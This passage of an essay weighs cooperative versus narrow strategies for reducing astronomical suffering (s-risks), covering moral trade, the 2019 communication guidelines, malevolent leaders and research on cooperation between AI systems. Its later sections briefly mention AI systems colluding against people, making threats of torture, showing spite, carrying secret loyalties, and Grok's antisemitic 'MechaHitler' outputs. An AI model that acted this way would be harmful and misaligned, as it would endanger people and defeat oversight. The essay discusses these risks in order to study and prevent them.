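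Moral uncertainty gives people a further reason to help their rivals, even if they get nothing back. They might hold their rivals' values if they had been raised differently or heard better arguments, so they have some reason to suspect that those values are worth something.

### Free riding among altruists

People who want to improve the world can also fail to cooperate without any ill will. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. One wants above all to reduce suffering and the other wants humanity to survive, but both see some value in research on preventing conflict between AI systems. Each believes that a dollar does 1.4 times as much good in their own favorite project as in the shared research, and sees no value in the other's favorite. If both fund their favorites, each gets the equivalent of $1,400 spent on the shared research. If both fund the research, each gets $2,000. But a donor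 who funds their favorite while the other funds the research gets $2,400. Economists call this free riding. The common advice to give to neglected causes can encourage it, since donors who follow it avoid what others already fund.

Whether donors gain from cooperating depends on how much better they think their favorite projects are than the research. With two donors, both gain from supporting the research only if each thinks their favorite is less than twice as good. A donor who thinks their favorite is ten times as good gains only if more than ten people take part. This is an argument for a narrow strategy if the donor's confidence is justified.

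Even altruists who agree about everything can fail to coordinate. Hayward's *Doing Our “Best”?* describes Henry, a graduate who wants to do as much good as possible and hopes to campaign for political reform. An organisation called Doing the Best We Can advises against it because the reforms, though immensely valuable, need many campaigners and so will probably fail. It tells him he could do more good by earning money and giving it away. Henry accepts this until he realises that his talented friends have all received the same advice. If they had gone into politics together, they might well have succeeded, so the prediction that reform would fail helped to cause its failure.

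Hayward calls this the altruist's dilemma, but unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, the best choice depends on what others do. A defecting Emacs club does better whatever the Vi club does, while Henry should campaign if enough others will and donate if they won't. Suppose a reform needs 1,000 campaigners and would do 1,000,000 units of good, and each of them could do 100 units by donating instead. If they all donated, they would do only a tenth as much good as the reform, but someone who campaigned alone would achieve nothing. The campaigners need some assurance that the others will take part, rather than a way to punish cheating.

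Hayward concludes that "do the act with the best expected results" can't be a complete guide for people who want the best results, because a group that reasons collectively can sometimes achieve more. The same argument applies to s-risk reforms that need a broad coalition, such as a treaty on AI. Judging each person's contribution separately may make these reforms look worse than they are. But the argument's strength depends on how many people would respond to it, and a few dozen suffering reducers can't secure a treaty even if they all act together. They would have to persuade many people with other values, which gives them a reason to cooperate.

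### Choices that are evidence of other choices

When two groups will never meet again and nobody is watching, repetition and reputation give them no reason to cooperate. Some decision theorists think there may still be one. Suppose the Emacs and Vi clubs make decisions in exactly the same way, like two copies of a computer program. Then either both help and get 10 each, or neither helps and they get 7.5 each. Douglas Hofstadter named this reasoning superrationality in 1983.

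The two sides needn't be exact copies. A club loses 10 by helping and gains 12.5 if the other helps, so by this reasoning it should help if the other is at least 80 percentage points more likely to help when it does than when it doesn't. The threshold for repeated games is the same because it also comes from dividing the loss by the gain. But in a repeated game one club's help causes the other's, while here it is only evidence that the other will help. People who think that only the effects of an action matter will reject the argument, since a club can't affect the other's choice and gains 10 by defecting either way.

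Even if one accepts the reasoning, the argument is weak between ordinary people. Caspar Oesterheld, who wrote the superrationality part of Tomasik's essay, gives the example of saving a stranger from drowning. In theory, your decision to save the stranger could be evidence that somebody would save you. But most people who see someone drowning aren't thinking about decision theory, and you may already know roughly how they would decide. In that case, your conclusion about superrationality is almost no evidence of what they'll do.

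In 2017 Oesterheld extended the idea to a universe or multiverse so large that it contains many beings who think about decisions much as we do but have different values. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) calls this evidential cooperation in large worlds. If we do what is good by those beings' values, we gain evidence that they will do what is good by ours. This may imply that everyone should try to maximise a weighted sum of the values of agents across the universe. A suffering reducer would then give some weight to a flourishing future on Earth, even if nobody on Earth reciprocated.

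The argument needs several premises. There must be enough such beings, and the value of an action must depend partly on what it is evidence for. The suffering reducer must care about suffering in places they can never reach and have a rough idea of what the distant beings want. Those beings must care about what happens here. Finally, the correlation must hold between people with different values. If a suffering reducer's concession is evidence only that other suffering reducers make concessions, it suggests more losses for their side and nothing in return.

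According to the Effective Altruism Foundation, a predecessor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that altruists should lean towards taking correlated choices into account even if they think this reasoning is probably wrong. If it is right, each decision matters far more, because it is correlated with the decisions of many similar agents. A critic could reply that almost any strange idea can win such a wager if its stakes are large enough. The practical implications are also unsettled. If distant beings commonly care about suffering and rarely share human ideals of a good life, the weighted sum might favor work on suffering, but nobody can check what they value. In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk was still researching what the idea would mean for its priorities.

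### The communication guidelines of 2019

The best-documented exchange between people focused on s-risks and people focused on extinction concerned how they write about the future. The Effective Altruism Foundation reports that the two groups did little work together until 2018. In 2019 it developed a pair of guidelines with Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

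Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) wrote *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* for writers focused on suffering. They worried most about readers who combine three beliefs: that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that one should always maximise expected value by one's own lights whatever others think, and that one should take one's ideas literally and act on them. Such a reader might try to cause human extinction. They therefore recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how the future could be bad overall. They asked writers who did discuss such fundamental questions to go beyond academic norms in presenting the best opposing arguments. The advice covered everything from social media to scholarly publications, and it put honesty before cooperation where the two conflicted.

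In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) addressed the other side, asking writers focused on extinction to acknowledge that humanity could survive and still create great suffering. He also asked them to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that many flourishing generations would be of great value, and to mention ways to reduce astronomical harms if they felt comfortable doing so and had a receptive audience. He didn't ask them to support proposals they found unpromising. Five organisations, including Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, endorsed the guidelines, as did Bostrom and Ord.

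Vollmer and colleagues describe Beckstead's guidelines as a response to their own. They hoped the arrangement would also bring joint retreats with AI alignment researchers, advice from senior researchers, and better access to donors and talented recruits. But they considered much of the advice in their own guidelines worth following even if they got nothing in return. An attempt to cause extinction would probably fail or increase suffering, and it could make people despise their whole community.

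Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1 million over two years to the Effective Altruism Foundation, in July 2019 according to Knutsson (2019). On its grant page, Open Philanthropy says it had felt ambivalent about the foundation's work and that a major purpose of the grant was greater emphasis on objectives that different value systems share. The page doesn't mention the guidelines. The foundation wrote that it expected its guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave this grant as an example.

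Knutsson, who had worked for the foundation's research arm, saw the arrangement as suppressing pessimistic views in return for money and influence. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with one of the foundation's managers that the grant might not have gone ahead without the guidelines. Torges, one of the foundation's directors, also asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of a paper that a journal had already accepted. The paper defended negative utilitarianism against the objection that it would justify destroying the world. Knutsson asked by email whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, and reports that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add beyond its grant page and that Torges couldn't share further information either.

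The organisations' own pages therefore show that the grant and the guidelines had related aims, but not that one was a condition of the other. Knutsson's account of private conversations is the only evidence for a closer link. Others thought his complaint was exaggerated. Peter Hurford, in the discussion of *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, a forum post about Knutsson's criticisms, called it very reasonable to have guidelines that avoid encouraging people to end the world.

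Another critic, commenting on the Effective Altruism Foundation's plans for 2020, thought the exchange was lopsided. The critic argued that people who value happiness and suffering equally gave up little by mentioning futures full of suffering, since they should already worry about them, while suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own moral views. The foundation replied that both sides were to represent their views honestly and mention considerations that mattered to the other, and that balanced writing would persuade more people anyway. It admitted that it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner.

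Tomasik's rule helps to explain the disagreement. Writing less about whether the future will be bad is a favor that requires little sacrifice from an organisation that mostly researches AI conflict, but much more from a philosopher who works on that question.

It is hard to tell whether the exchange was worthwhile. The foundation held a workshop in May 2019 with 21 researchers from organisations including DeepMind and OpenAI, but this was before Beckstead's guidelines were final. It planned to assess the guidelines at the end of 2020. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) postponed this by a few months and later, after talks with Open Philanthropy, extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022 (*Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*). There was some sign of a drawback by then, as the center's 2022 review described the growth of its community as modest and noted that its care in communicating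 about s-risks limited its means of outreach. The episode is also only proxy evidence about s-risks, since it shows only that two small communities with many shared contacts could agree on how to write.

### Favors that nobody returns

Reciprocity works poorly between groups of very different strength. Suppose the Emacs club shrinks until its help is worth only 1.25 to the Vi club, while the Vi club still loses 10 by helping. However often they meet, the Vi club has no selfish reason to give that help, and would return only favors that require it to give up less than 1.25. A small movement is therefore unlikely to win concessions that require a large sacrifice from a stronger group through reciprocity alone. Tomasik's advice to be especially nice to powerful value systems makes sense for weak groups, but it gives strong groups much less reason to be nice to weak ones.

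Retaliation is also harder with many players. If one of fifty AI companies starts running programs that suffer, the other forty-nine could punish it by abandoning their own restraint, but they would also hurt one another and create more suffering. Suffering reducers would need a penalty that falls only on the offender, such as a boycott or the loss of a government contract. Tomasik accepts that turning defection into cooperation is much harder in such many-player dilemmas, and that one group's efforts may have no effect.

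Even with only two sides, generosity can fail. Tomasik gives the example of President Obama, who repeatedly tried to compromise with Republicans in Congress and, in Tomasik's view, got nothing in return for his concessions. A player of a repeated prisoner's dilemma shouldn't keep cooperating with someone who keeps defecting, and Tomasik thinks a side in this situation has to go on the offensive. He also believes that people with a popular position often do better by standing firm than by giving way to noisy opponents. This advice is less useful to suffering reducers, whose position isn't popular and who have few means of going on the offensive.

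As with moral trade, it can be hard to know whether the other side has really made a concession. It is especially hard with governments and large organisations, because the effects of a policy change may be spread out and expensive to measure. Tomasik warns that for small exchanges, negotiating and checking may take more resources than the exchange is worth.

According to Vinding, instinct can mislead people into attacking outsiders to prove their loyalty to a cause, or into giving way too often because they want to fit in and dislike confrontation. Tomasik still recommends starting with a friendly gesture, because a group that expects others to defect, and acts accordingly, may cause them to do so. It is safest to begin with a small favor whose return is easy to check.

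## Reforms that many value systems can support

People who want a reform for their own reasons will support it even if they have never heard of s-risks, so suffering reducers don't have to rely on returned favors. Cooperative reformers therefore look for measures that would help prevent astronomical suffering and also achieve something many others already value.

### Starting from risk factors

Nobody knows which s-risk is most likely, so the search for reforms usually starts from risk factors, conditions that make many s-risks more likely or more severe. The idea comes from disaster prevention, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*. Poor governance doesn't cause any particular disaster, but it can hinder the response and so increase the damage.

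Reformers list these conditions, pick out the ones that also raise the risk of extinction or harm people today, and look for ways to act on those. Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, suggests several candidates, including narrow moral concern, incentives to ignore harm, vengefulness among powerful people, fanaticism and escalating conflict. Conflict is the clearest fit because it could lead someone to threaten mass torture, could end in nuclear war, and kills people now. Advanced technology is a harder case because it could multiply suffering, but most people want its benefits. People with different values can still support developing it carefully, though this is much less than a suffering reducer might want.

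Baumann (2020), in *Common ground for longtermists*, names four areas where people focused on suffering and people focused on a flourishing future can work together:

- **Better values.** Both groups want people to care impartially about all sentient beings, including those not yet born.
- **Compromise instead of conflict.** Wars between great powers threaten survival and also make s-risks more likely. Technology can sometimes remove the conflict altogether, as when cultured meat spares animals without changing anyone's diet.
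- **Foresight.** Both groups would rather have careful reflection guide the future than blind competition, especially over AI and space settlement.
- **Better politics.** A permanent global dictatorship would be terrible by almost anyone's standards.

Preventing extinction isn't on the list because it has no value under some suffering-focused views. But Baumann notes that work against nuclear war may also make the world more stable, and that if humans died out, a civilisation with worse values might settle space instead.

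Some of these areas could unite more people than others. Baumann acknowledges that the moral outlook in the first area is uncommon outside the effective altruism movement. Far more people want to avoid a great-power war than want to give moral weight to insects or software, so a reformer who needs a large coalition should probably start with preventing war.

### Proxies for future suffering

Nobody can measure suffering that hasn't happened yet, so Ajantaival recommends aiming at "common-ground proxies". These are conditions that are easier to influence, that tend to go along with less future suffering, and that many people want anyway. He prefers positive proxies, such as cooperative norms around new technology, to negative ones, such as less sadism.

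A good proxy for reducing s-risks should motivate people. Reducing s-risks is abstract and endless, and success may produce nothing visible, whereas most people prefer a goal they can build towards and finish. The proxy should also help people with different aims to coordinate, so that they don't see the work as taking resources away from other problems. It should be measurable too, so that people can tell whether they are making progress.

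Ajantaival's own suggestions are easier to coordinate around than to measure. They include "optimally inclusive moral concern" and improving how institutions form their beliefs, neither of which has an agreed unit of measurement. He says there is no clear consensus on the best proxies, and warns against pursuing any proxy so hard that it no longer serves the real goal.

Rewording a goal to attract allies can also change it. Ajantaival's list for people focused on s-risks includes promoting concern for suffering. The closest item on his common-ground list is inclusive moral concern. But someone could care about every sentient being and still accept a great deal of suffering for the sake of more happiness.

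Reducing political polarization is a distant proxy for reducing s-risks. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay published in February 2026, points to Weimar Germany, where the Communists and Nazis together won 13% of the vote in 1928 and 56% by 1933, while violence by each provoked more from the other. The essay favors proportional representation because a party that calls all the others evil will struggle to find coalition partners. But Weimar Germany already had proportional representation. Voting reform would reduce s-risks in this way only if it reduced polarization, less polarization made conflict less severe, and less conflict now led to fewer catastrophic threats later. Surveys can test the first of these links, but nobody can yet test the last.

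### Many moderate risks or one eliminated

Ajantaival thinks that risk factors compound, so the worst outcomes are most likely where several occur together. For example, polarization can help a cruel leader gain power, and that leader may then block efforts to prevent s-risks while new technology multiplies the harm. Ajantaival concludes that keeping many factors at fairly safe levels is better than eliminating one.

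This doesn't follow from compounding alone. Suppose a disaster needs a cruel leader, a bitter conflict and powerful technology, and its risk is proportional to the product of their levels. If each level is 0.8, the product is about 0.51. Reformers who can reduce the levels by a total of 0.6 could lower all three to 0.6, which brings the product to about 0.22, or lower one to 0.2, which brings it to about 0.13. Concentrating on one factor works better here, and if they could eliminate that factor, the risk would be zero.

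The case for spreading the effort is stronger if progress on each factor gets harder. Suppose halving any factor takes one unit of effort and halving it again takes two more. With three units, reformers could halve all three factors and cut the risk to an eighth, or halve one factor twice and cut it only to a quarter. The assumption that progress gets harder is often plausible, since people usually take the easiest measures first and nobody expects to abolish conflict. Spreading the effort also makes sense if reformers don't know which factors matter, because they are less likely to waste all of it.

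History offers some indirect support for the idea that dangers combine. The essay on fanaticism analyses mass violence since 1800 and attributes 69% of the deaths to fanatical actors and 60% to totalitarian regimes, with a large overlap. Of 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people, the ten worst account for 68% of the deaths. Factors that multiply one another would produce this pattern, but so could other processes. The data also leave out countries that had a fanatical movement or a dictator but no mass killing, and without these we can't tell whether the combination is worse than the sum of its parts. Deaths in past mass violence are also only proxy evidence about astronomical suffering.

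### Agreeing for different reasons

Members of a coalition don't need to agree on why a reform is good. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that judges often agree on how to decide a case while disagreeing about the underlying theory, or without having one. Similarly, one person might support a ban on AI systems that make threats because threats could start a war, another because extortion is wrong in itself, and a third because someone might carry out a threat to cause vast suffering.

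Sunstein contrasts these agreements with ones in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. Parts of Baumann's list look more like the second kind. Nearly everyone supports "better values", for example, but people disagree about which values are better. Reformers will learn more about their support by proposing a specific rule.

The philosopher John Rawls wanted something deeper than agreement on single cases. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he describes an "overlapping consensus" in which people with different religions and philosophies endorse the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own views. He distinguishes this from a truce like the one between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, who tolerated each other only while neither side could win.

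By this standard, the bargain over space settlement is a truce, which the settlers might break once they were out of reach. If they came to believe that nobody should create beings in torment, they would keep the safeguards no matter how powerful they became. Shared principles are therefore especially valuable to a weak movement, although they are harder to achieve than a bargain.

Allies who support a reform for different reasons may stop supporting it at different times. Suppose most supporters of limits on AI systems want to prevent human extinction. If engineers find a way to make extinction very unlikely, these supporters may want to lift the limits, even if digital minds could still suffer. Suffering reducers could guard against this by writing protections for digital minds into the law from the start, but they might lose some of the allies they need to pass it.

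### Votes in a moral parliament

The same kind of coalition can form within one person who is unsure which moral view is right. Bostrom and Ord proposed imagining a "moral parliament", in which each view has delegates in proportion to the probability the person gives it. The delegates bargain and vote on what the person should do.

Suppose someone gives suffering-focused views 20 of the 100 seats, and each delegate controls an equal share of a budget. If the suffering-focused delegates spend their entire shares on s-risks and the others each spend a tenth of theirs, s-risks receive 20 + 8 = 28% of the budget. With only one suffering-focused delegate, s-risks would still receive about 11%, nearly all of it from delegates with other views. Those delegates have reason to contribute because most moral views count severe suffering as bad, while differing much more on what makes a future good.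 Ajantaival adds, citing Vinding, that popular views about population ethics strongly favor preventing outcomes with large numbers of miserable beings.

But giving s-risks a tenth of the budget is only an assumption. The parliament makes s-risks hard to ignore, though not the top priority. Delegates can agree that torture is terrible and still put other things first. A delegate who cares mainly about humanity's survival, for example, may think s-risks are too unlikely to deserve that much.

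Moral uncertainty also supports the rival argument that we should perhaps keep humanity alive so that wiser people can work out what is valuable. They could still decide to settle space cautiously or not at all, whereas extinction would permanently remove the choice. On this argument, even someone who leans towards a suffering-focused view should give survival a high priority.

Gloor answered this argument in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018). The option has value only if the people in charge later are willing and able to use it well, and in most of the worst futures they aren't. Suppose there is a 70% chance that thoughtful people will control the future, which would contain 1 unit of suffering if they never reconsidered their plans. There is a 30% chance that nobody thoughtful will control it, and that future would contain 99 units. Expected suffering is then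 0.7 + 29.7 = 30.4 units. Even if the thoughtful people reconsidered and prevented all the suffering in their futures, they would remove only about 2% of the total. The figures are invented, but the argument holds whenever most of the expected suffering is in futures that nobody thoughtful controls.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives a reason to take such futures seriously. Fanatics who are certain they are right would want to fix their values permanently instead of reflecting on them, and powerful AI could let them. The essay also cites research finding that about 20% of people in Western societies didn't think their beliefs should be based on evidence.

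The reply weakens the case for ensuring survival in all circumstances, but humanity's options still have value. A permanent dictatorship would destroy those options almost as completely as extinction would. People who accept either argument therefore have reason to prevent anyone unwilling to change course from controlling the world's future.

### Keeping malevolent people from power

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) use "malevolent" to describe people with very high levels of at least some of the four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and they fear that someone similar could gain control of far more powerful technology.

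Malevolent leaders worry people with very different aims. Such leaders tend to take more risks, so they may ignore warnings about a dangerous AI system or escalate a war, which matters to anyone who wants humanity to survive. They also do great harm to the people they rule today. For suffering reducers, the greatest danger is a sadist with advanced technology and nobody left to restrain them. Suffering reducers can support this reform even if they doubt that a large future would be good, because such a ruler could bring about something worse than extinction.

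Althaus and Baumann describe much of their evidence as fairly weak. Historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm, and political instability may both cause atrocities and help ruthless people rise. Still, personality seems to matter to some extent, since Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but caused far less harm.

One proposed reform is to screen people before they take very powerful positions. Today's questionnaires are easy to fool, so Althaus and Baumann suggest developing tests that are harder to manipulate, perhaps using reports from former colleagues or brain scans. This would be difficult, partly because many studies of psychopathy use prisoners, whereas the most dangerous people may have enough self-control to stay out of prison. Researchers also disagree about what to measure. According to *Reimagining malevolence*, attempts to separate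 sadism from psychopathy have mostly failed.

Even a good test would wrongly flag many people, because dangerous people are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are dangerous, and a test identifies 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 90 dangerous people and 495 harmless ones. A positive result could justify a closer look at someone, but hardly a ban from office. Althaus and Baumann also worry that governments might use such tests to brand their opponents as psychopaths.

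Limiting leaders' power doesn't require anyone to diagnose malevolence. Elections, independent courts and the separation of powers already limit it, and Althaus and Baumann think that many of the most promising political measures are probably in place already. Much less has been done about malevolence itself. In *What is malevolence?*, Althaus, Nguyen and Harris (2024) write that they know of almost no published studies of malevolent traits that consider the long-term future. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours rates the problem as "sometimes recommended" because it knows of fewer good opportunities in this area than in its top priority areas. *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence* suggests trying out tests of malevolence at effective altruist organisations.

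More recent work has turned from leaders' personalities to the movements behind them. *Mapping Threats from Terrorists and Tyrants* (Ebner and Whitehouse 2026), from the think tank Carnegie Europe, offers a framework for detecting psychological and social risk factors for mass violence in people's language. It shows that ordinary security research can also address a risk factor for s-risks. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which Althaus co-wrote, recommends preventing coups that rely on AI. For example, developers could train models to refuse to take part, and auditors could check the models for secret loyalties.

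Part of that essay deals with a danger mostly specific to s-risks, that fanatics might want their enemies to suffer forever. Its survey covered 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 met the criteria for the analysis. Among those who met them, 11–14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish all evil people forever. They also said separately that the worst people should suffer unbearable pain forever and that at least 1% of humanity deserves it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the figure was 19–25%.

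The essay warns that answers to such abstract questions are unreliable, that the online samples weren't representative, and that some participants may have clicked through without thinking. Hardly any of them will ever have the power to build a hell, so the survey is only weak evidence about what a future ruler would do. But it suggests that the wish for eternal punishment isn't confined to a handful of sadists. Someone who cared only about preventing extinction would have little reason to study this.

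Some readers of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* thought it had misidentified the danger. An Indonesian scholar pointed to the killings of 500,000 to 1 million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which Western powers had encouraged while presenting themselves as defenders of freedom. The reply was that fanatical anti-communism had largely driven these crimes, and that liberal democracies have ways to expose and correct their own. Althaus agreed that liberals shouldn't assume they are immune to error. Another critic blamed imbalances of power, arguing that the Mongols needed little ideology to conquer much of Asia. This critic wanted power to be spread widely because even a benevolent ruler's values can change.

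These people could still agree on some reforms, as Sunstein describes. Whether the main danger is cruelty, fanaticism or unequal power, it makes sense to stop anyone from gaining sole control of the most powerful AI systems. They would find it harder to agree on the essay's proposals to strengthen liberal democracies against their rivals, and those rivals would surely object.

### Research on cooperation between AI systems

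A conflict between AI systems could be disastrous even if nobody in charge of them is malevolent. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Jesse Clifton's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, covers how such systems could bargain, how they could make credible promises, and how people should supervise systems that negotiate for them.

Baumann (2021), in *How can we reduce s-risks?*, considers surrogate goals a particularly promising proposal. Suppose an AI system cares about people, and a hostile system threatens to torture simulated people unless the first system hands over resources. The first system's designers could make it care just as much about something harmless, such as whether a worthless file is deleted. The hostile system might then threaten to delete the file instead, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat.

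This works only if the AI system responds to both kinds of threat in almost the same way. If it gives in less readily when the file is at stake, the hostile system will go back to threatening people. If it gives in more readily, it will attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made. The AI system may still lose its resources. The Center for Reducing Suffering's open research questions include what prevents designers from implementing surrogate goals successfully, and whether a better understanding of game theory could backfire.

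Other people have more ordinary reasons to want AI systems to cooperate. Companies need their software to deal reliably with other companies' software, and people focused on extinction risk want to prevent wars and arms races that AI could make worse. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research in this field, started in 2021 with a commitment of $15 million. Its report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI systems can fail. They may fail to coordinate even though they have the same goals, come into conflict because their goals differ, or collude against people.

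Researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems cooperate. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report on a contest in which language-model agents met unfamiliar partners in simulated social situations where their interests partly conflicted. The agents fell well short of reliable cooperation, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. Because the contest took place in 2024, its results are a poor guide to what current models can do. They are also only indirect evidence about s-risks, since failing to persuade neighbors is very different from threatening torture.

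The part of this research most specific to s-risks concerns how AI systems behave after cooperation fails. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Taylor (2025) lists traits that could lead powerful AI systems to cause s-risks, including spite, a desire to punish severely and a tendency to make large threats. The essay recommends testing AI models for fanatical traits and training them to be compassionate and cooperative. It mentions that in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok made extremely antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".

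Developers already have commercial reasons to prevent that sort of behavior, because customers see it. They have much less reason to study how a system would carry out a threat in a war between AI systems, since a product could sell well for years without that research. People who care about s-risks may have to fund it themselves.

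## What a narrow aim gains: neglected work and direct effect

The main argument for a narrow strategy is that some work, such as research on how AI systems carry out threats, may not happen unless suffering reducers do it. Reforms that many people want already have allies, so they may not need much help from suffering reducers. Governments and charities will keep trying to prevent wars and protect democracy whether or not a few dozen people worried about s-risks join them.

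### Neglect and coincidence

DiGiovanni points out that in a neglected field, other people are less likely to have already taken the best opportunities. The study of s-risks is small enough that one donor or one good researcher can make a visible difference. The Center on Long-Term Risk asked donors for $400,000 to reach its target budget for 2026, whereas the Cooperative AI Foundation started with a commitment of $15 million.

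Someone who claims that the best way to prevent astronomical torture is also the one that voters, donors and AI companies like best should have evidence for it. If 100 projects were ranked by how much of the worst suffering they would prevent, and then by popularity, the chance that the same project came first in both would be 1 in 100 if the rankings were unrelated. They probably are related, since war, for example, is bad by almost anyone's standards, but that doesn't guarantee that the same project comes first in both. Effective altruists call this sort of claim "suspicious convergence". People may accept it too easily because they like to be liked.

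The suspicion is stronger for some projects than for others. A treaty can't work without broad support, so popularity helps make it effective. Popularity matters little for research that three people can do by themselves, even if nobody else cares about it.

DiGiovanni also notes that few people set out to reduce s-risks, but many do work that may reduce them anyway, such as easing political polarization. If the best ways to prevent s-risks are among these efforts, the problem is less neglected than it looks, and the argument from neglect is weaker.

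### A model of the next unit of effort

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how neglect and popularity trade off. Suppose an extra unit of effort on a cause is worth a/B, where a is the cause's relevance to suffering and B is the effort people have already spent on it. Returns diminish, so doubling B halves the value of the next unit. A shared cause also attracts allies. If each unit that suffering reducers give draws in L more units from other people, that unit is worth (1 + L) × a/B.

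Suppose the shared cause has a = 1 and B = 100, and the narrow cause has a = 0.2 and B = 2. A unit is worth (1 + L)/100 in the shared cause and 0.2/2 = 0.1 in the narrow one. The shared cause is worth more only if L is greater than 9, meaning that suffering reducers would have to bring in more than nine units of other people's effort for each unit of their own.

This result is sensitive to how much relevant work already exists. Suppose people with other motives have already done eight units of work that serves the narrow purpose, without calling it s-risk research. B is then 10 instead of 2, a unit of narrow work is worth only 0.02, and the shared cause is the better choice whenever L is greater than 1. The effect is the same if suffering reducers do those eight units themselves, so even a real advantage shrinks as a field grows.

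L is also easy to overestimate. A matching grant counts only if the other donor wouldn't have given the money anyway, and in a crowded cause a new donation may lead someone else to give less. Narrow projects, on the other hand, can attract opponents. If each unit spent on lobbying against space settlement provokes 0.9 units of equally effective lobbying for it, the value of that unit falls from 0.1 to 0.01, which is what a unit spent on the shared cause achieves with no allies. In this model, narrow projects therefore look best when nobody has a reason to fight them.

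The formula is least believable for very small fields, because it makes the first efforts look almost infinitely valuable. Like the political reform in Hayward's example, some research achieves nothing until enough people work on it.

### Priorities for people who put the downside first

In his 2018 essay on cause prioritization, Gloor worked out which projects best serve "downside-focused" value systems, meaning those that, given what we know about the world, mainly recommend making bad outcomes less likely. These include most suffering-focused views and some views mainly concerned with inequality or frustrated preferences. Whether a view counts as downside-focused also depends on what a person expects the future to hold.

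Gloor imagines a 10% chance that life on Earth continues indefinitely as it is now, with its diseases and factory farms, and a 10% chance that space settlement leads to astronomical suffering. One project would turn all the business-as-usual futures into paradise. Another would make the astronomical disaster one percentage point less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the disaster contains a million times as much suffering as business as usual. The paradise project then prevents 0.1 units of expected suffering, and the other prevents 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 units. A downside-focused person should therefore leave building utopia to others.

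The conclusion depends on the disaster being reasonably likely. If its probability were one in a billion, eliminating it would prevent only 0.001 units, and the paradise project would be better even for someone who cared only about suffering.

Gloor's view of human extinction is harder for most people to accept. He guessed that 80–90% of large catastrophes from pandemics or nuclear war would only delay space settlement, because civilisation would recover. Preventing these catastrophes makes settlement somewhat more likely, which is bad for someone who expects it to bring suffering. It also avoids a recovery that might leave people with worse values and more hostile governments. Gloor tentatively thought the harm was greater than the benefit, though he said new insights could change this. He didn't conclude that anyone should make extinction more likely. He thought reducing extinction risk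 could be part of a fair compromise, and that downside-focused people should look for more cooperative ways to reduce suffering.

AI is different because a system that destroyed humanity would probably settle space for its own purposes. Gloor considered work on AI alignment probably good for downside-focused views, even though a near miss could be worse than a complete failure. He especially favored methods that fail safely, such as building systems that let people correct them. He also thought developers shouldn't try to encode all of human values in early AI systems. Many alignment researchers want the same things for other reasons, so in this case a narrow search led to work with broader support.

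One reader objected that Gloor's category puts very different people together. Someone who gives suffering slightly more weight than happiness agrees about almost everything with a classical utilitarian, who weighs the two equally, but may have little in common with a strict negative utilitarian. Gloor replied that he was sorting views by the projects that follow from them in practice, and that these tend to fall into two large clusters.

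### Who should do the work

Gloor has since written about how hard it is to turn this priority into useful work. Researchers usually start with a known problem and look for a solution. The first s-risk researchers started with the worst possible outcome by their own values and then looked for ways it might happen. This approach risks bias, because people who look for reasons to worry tend to find them. It also requires forecasts about the world after AI has transformed it, and there is little evidence that anyone can make such forecasts well.

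In the model, this difficulty lowers a. If nobody knows what would help, the relevance of the narrow cause might be 0.02 instead of 0.2. A unit of effort would then be worth 0.01, the same as in the shared cause with no allies.

Gloor still thinks progress is possible, because an agent keeps pursuing its goals as its circumstances change. Anyone who can influence the goals of powerful AI systems doesn't need to predict every situation those systems will face. Developers could, for example, try to stop spiteful or sadistic tendencies from emerging in training. That requires understanding how AI systems learn, which most people who entered the field because of their moral views have not specialised in. Gloor therefore asks alignment researchers interested in big-picture strategy to watch for promising measures, and warns them not to assume that the s-risk community is already handling everything.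 He acknowledges that it may still be too early to design the safeguards.

This suggests that people with different values could divide the work. A community whose members disagree about the future can judge its projects by their combined effect. Nobody knows whether a little more alignment work raises or lowers s-risks overall, but Gloor expects it to affect them less than the best targeted measures would. The community could therefore pursue both and reduce s-risks on balance.

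As a rough guide to the proportions, the model has 100 units of effort in the shared cause and 2 in the narrow one. Someone who cared only about suffering, and ignored the effect of allies, would want 85 units in the shared cause and 17 in the narrow one, because the next unit would then be worth the same in each (1/85 = 0.2/17). If suffering reducers supply ten of the shared cause's units, they could move all ten and the narrow cause would still have only 12, fewer than they would want. The shared cause would keep 90 units, and its other supporters would hardly notice the change.

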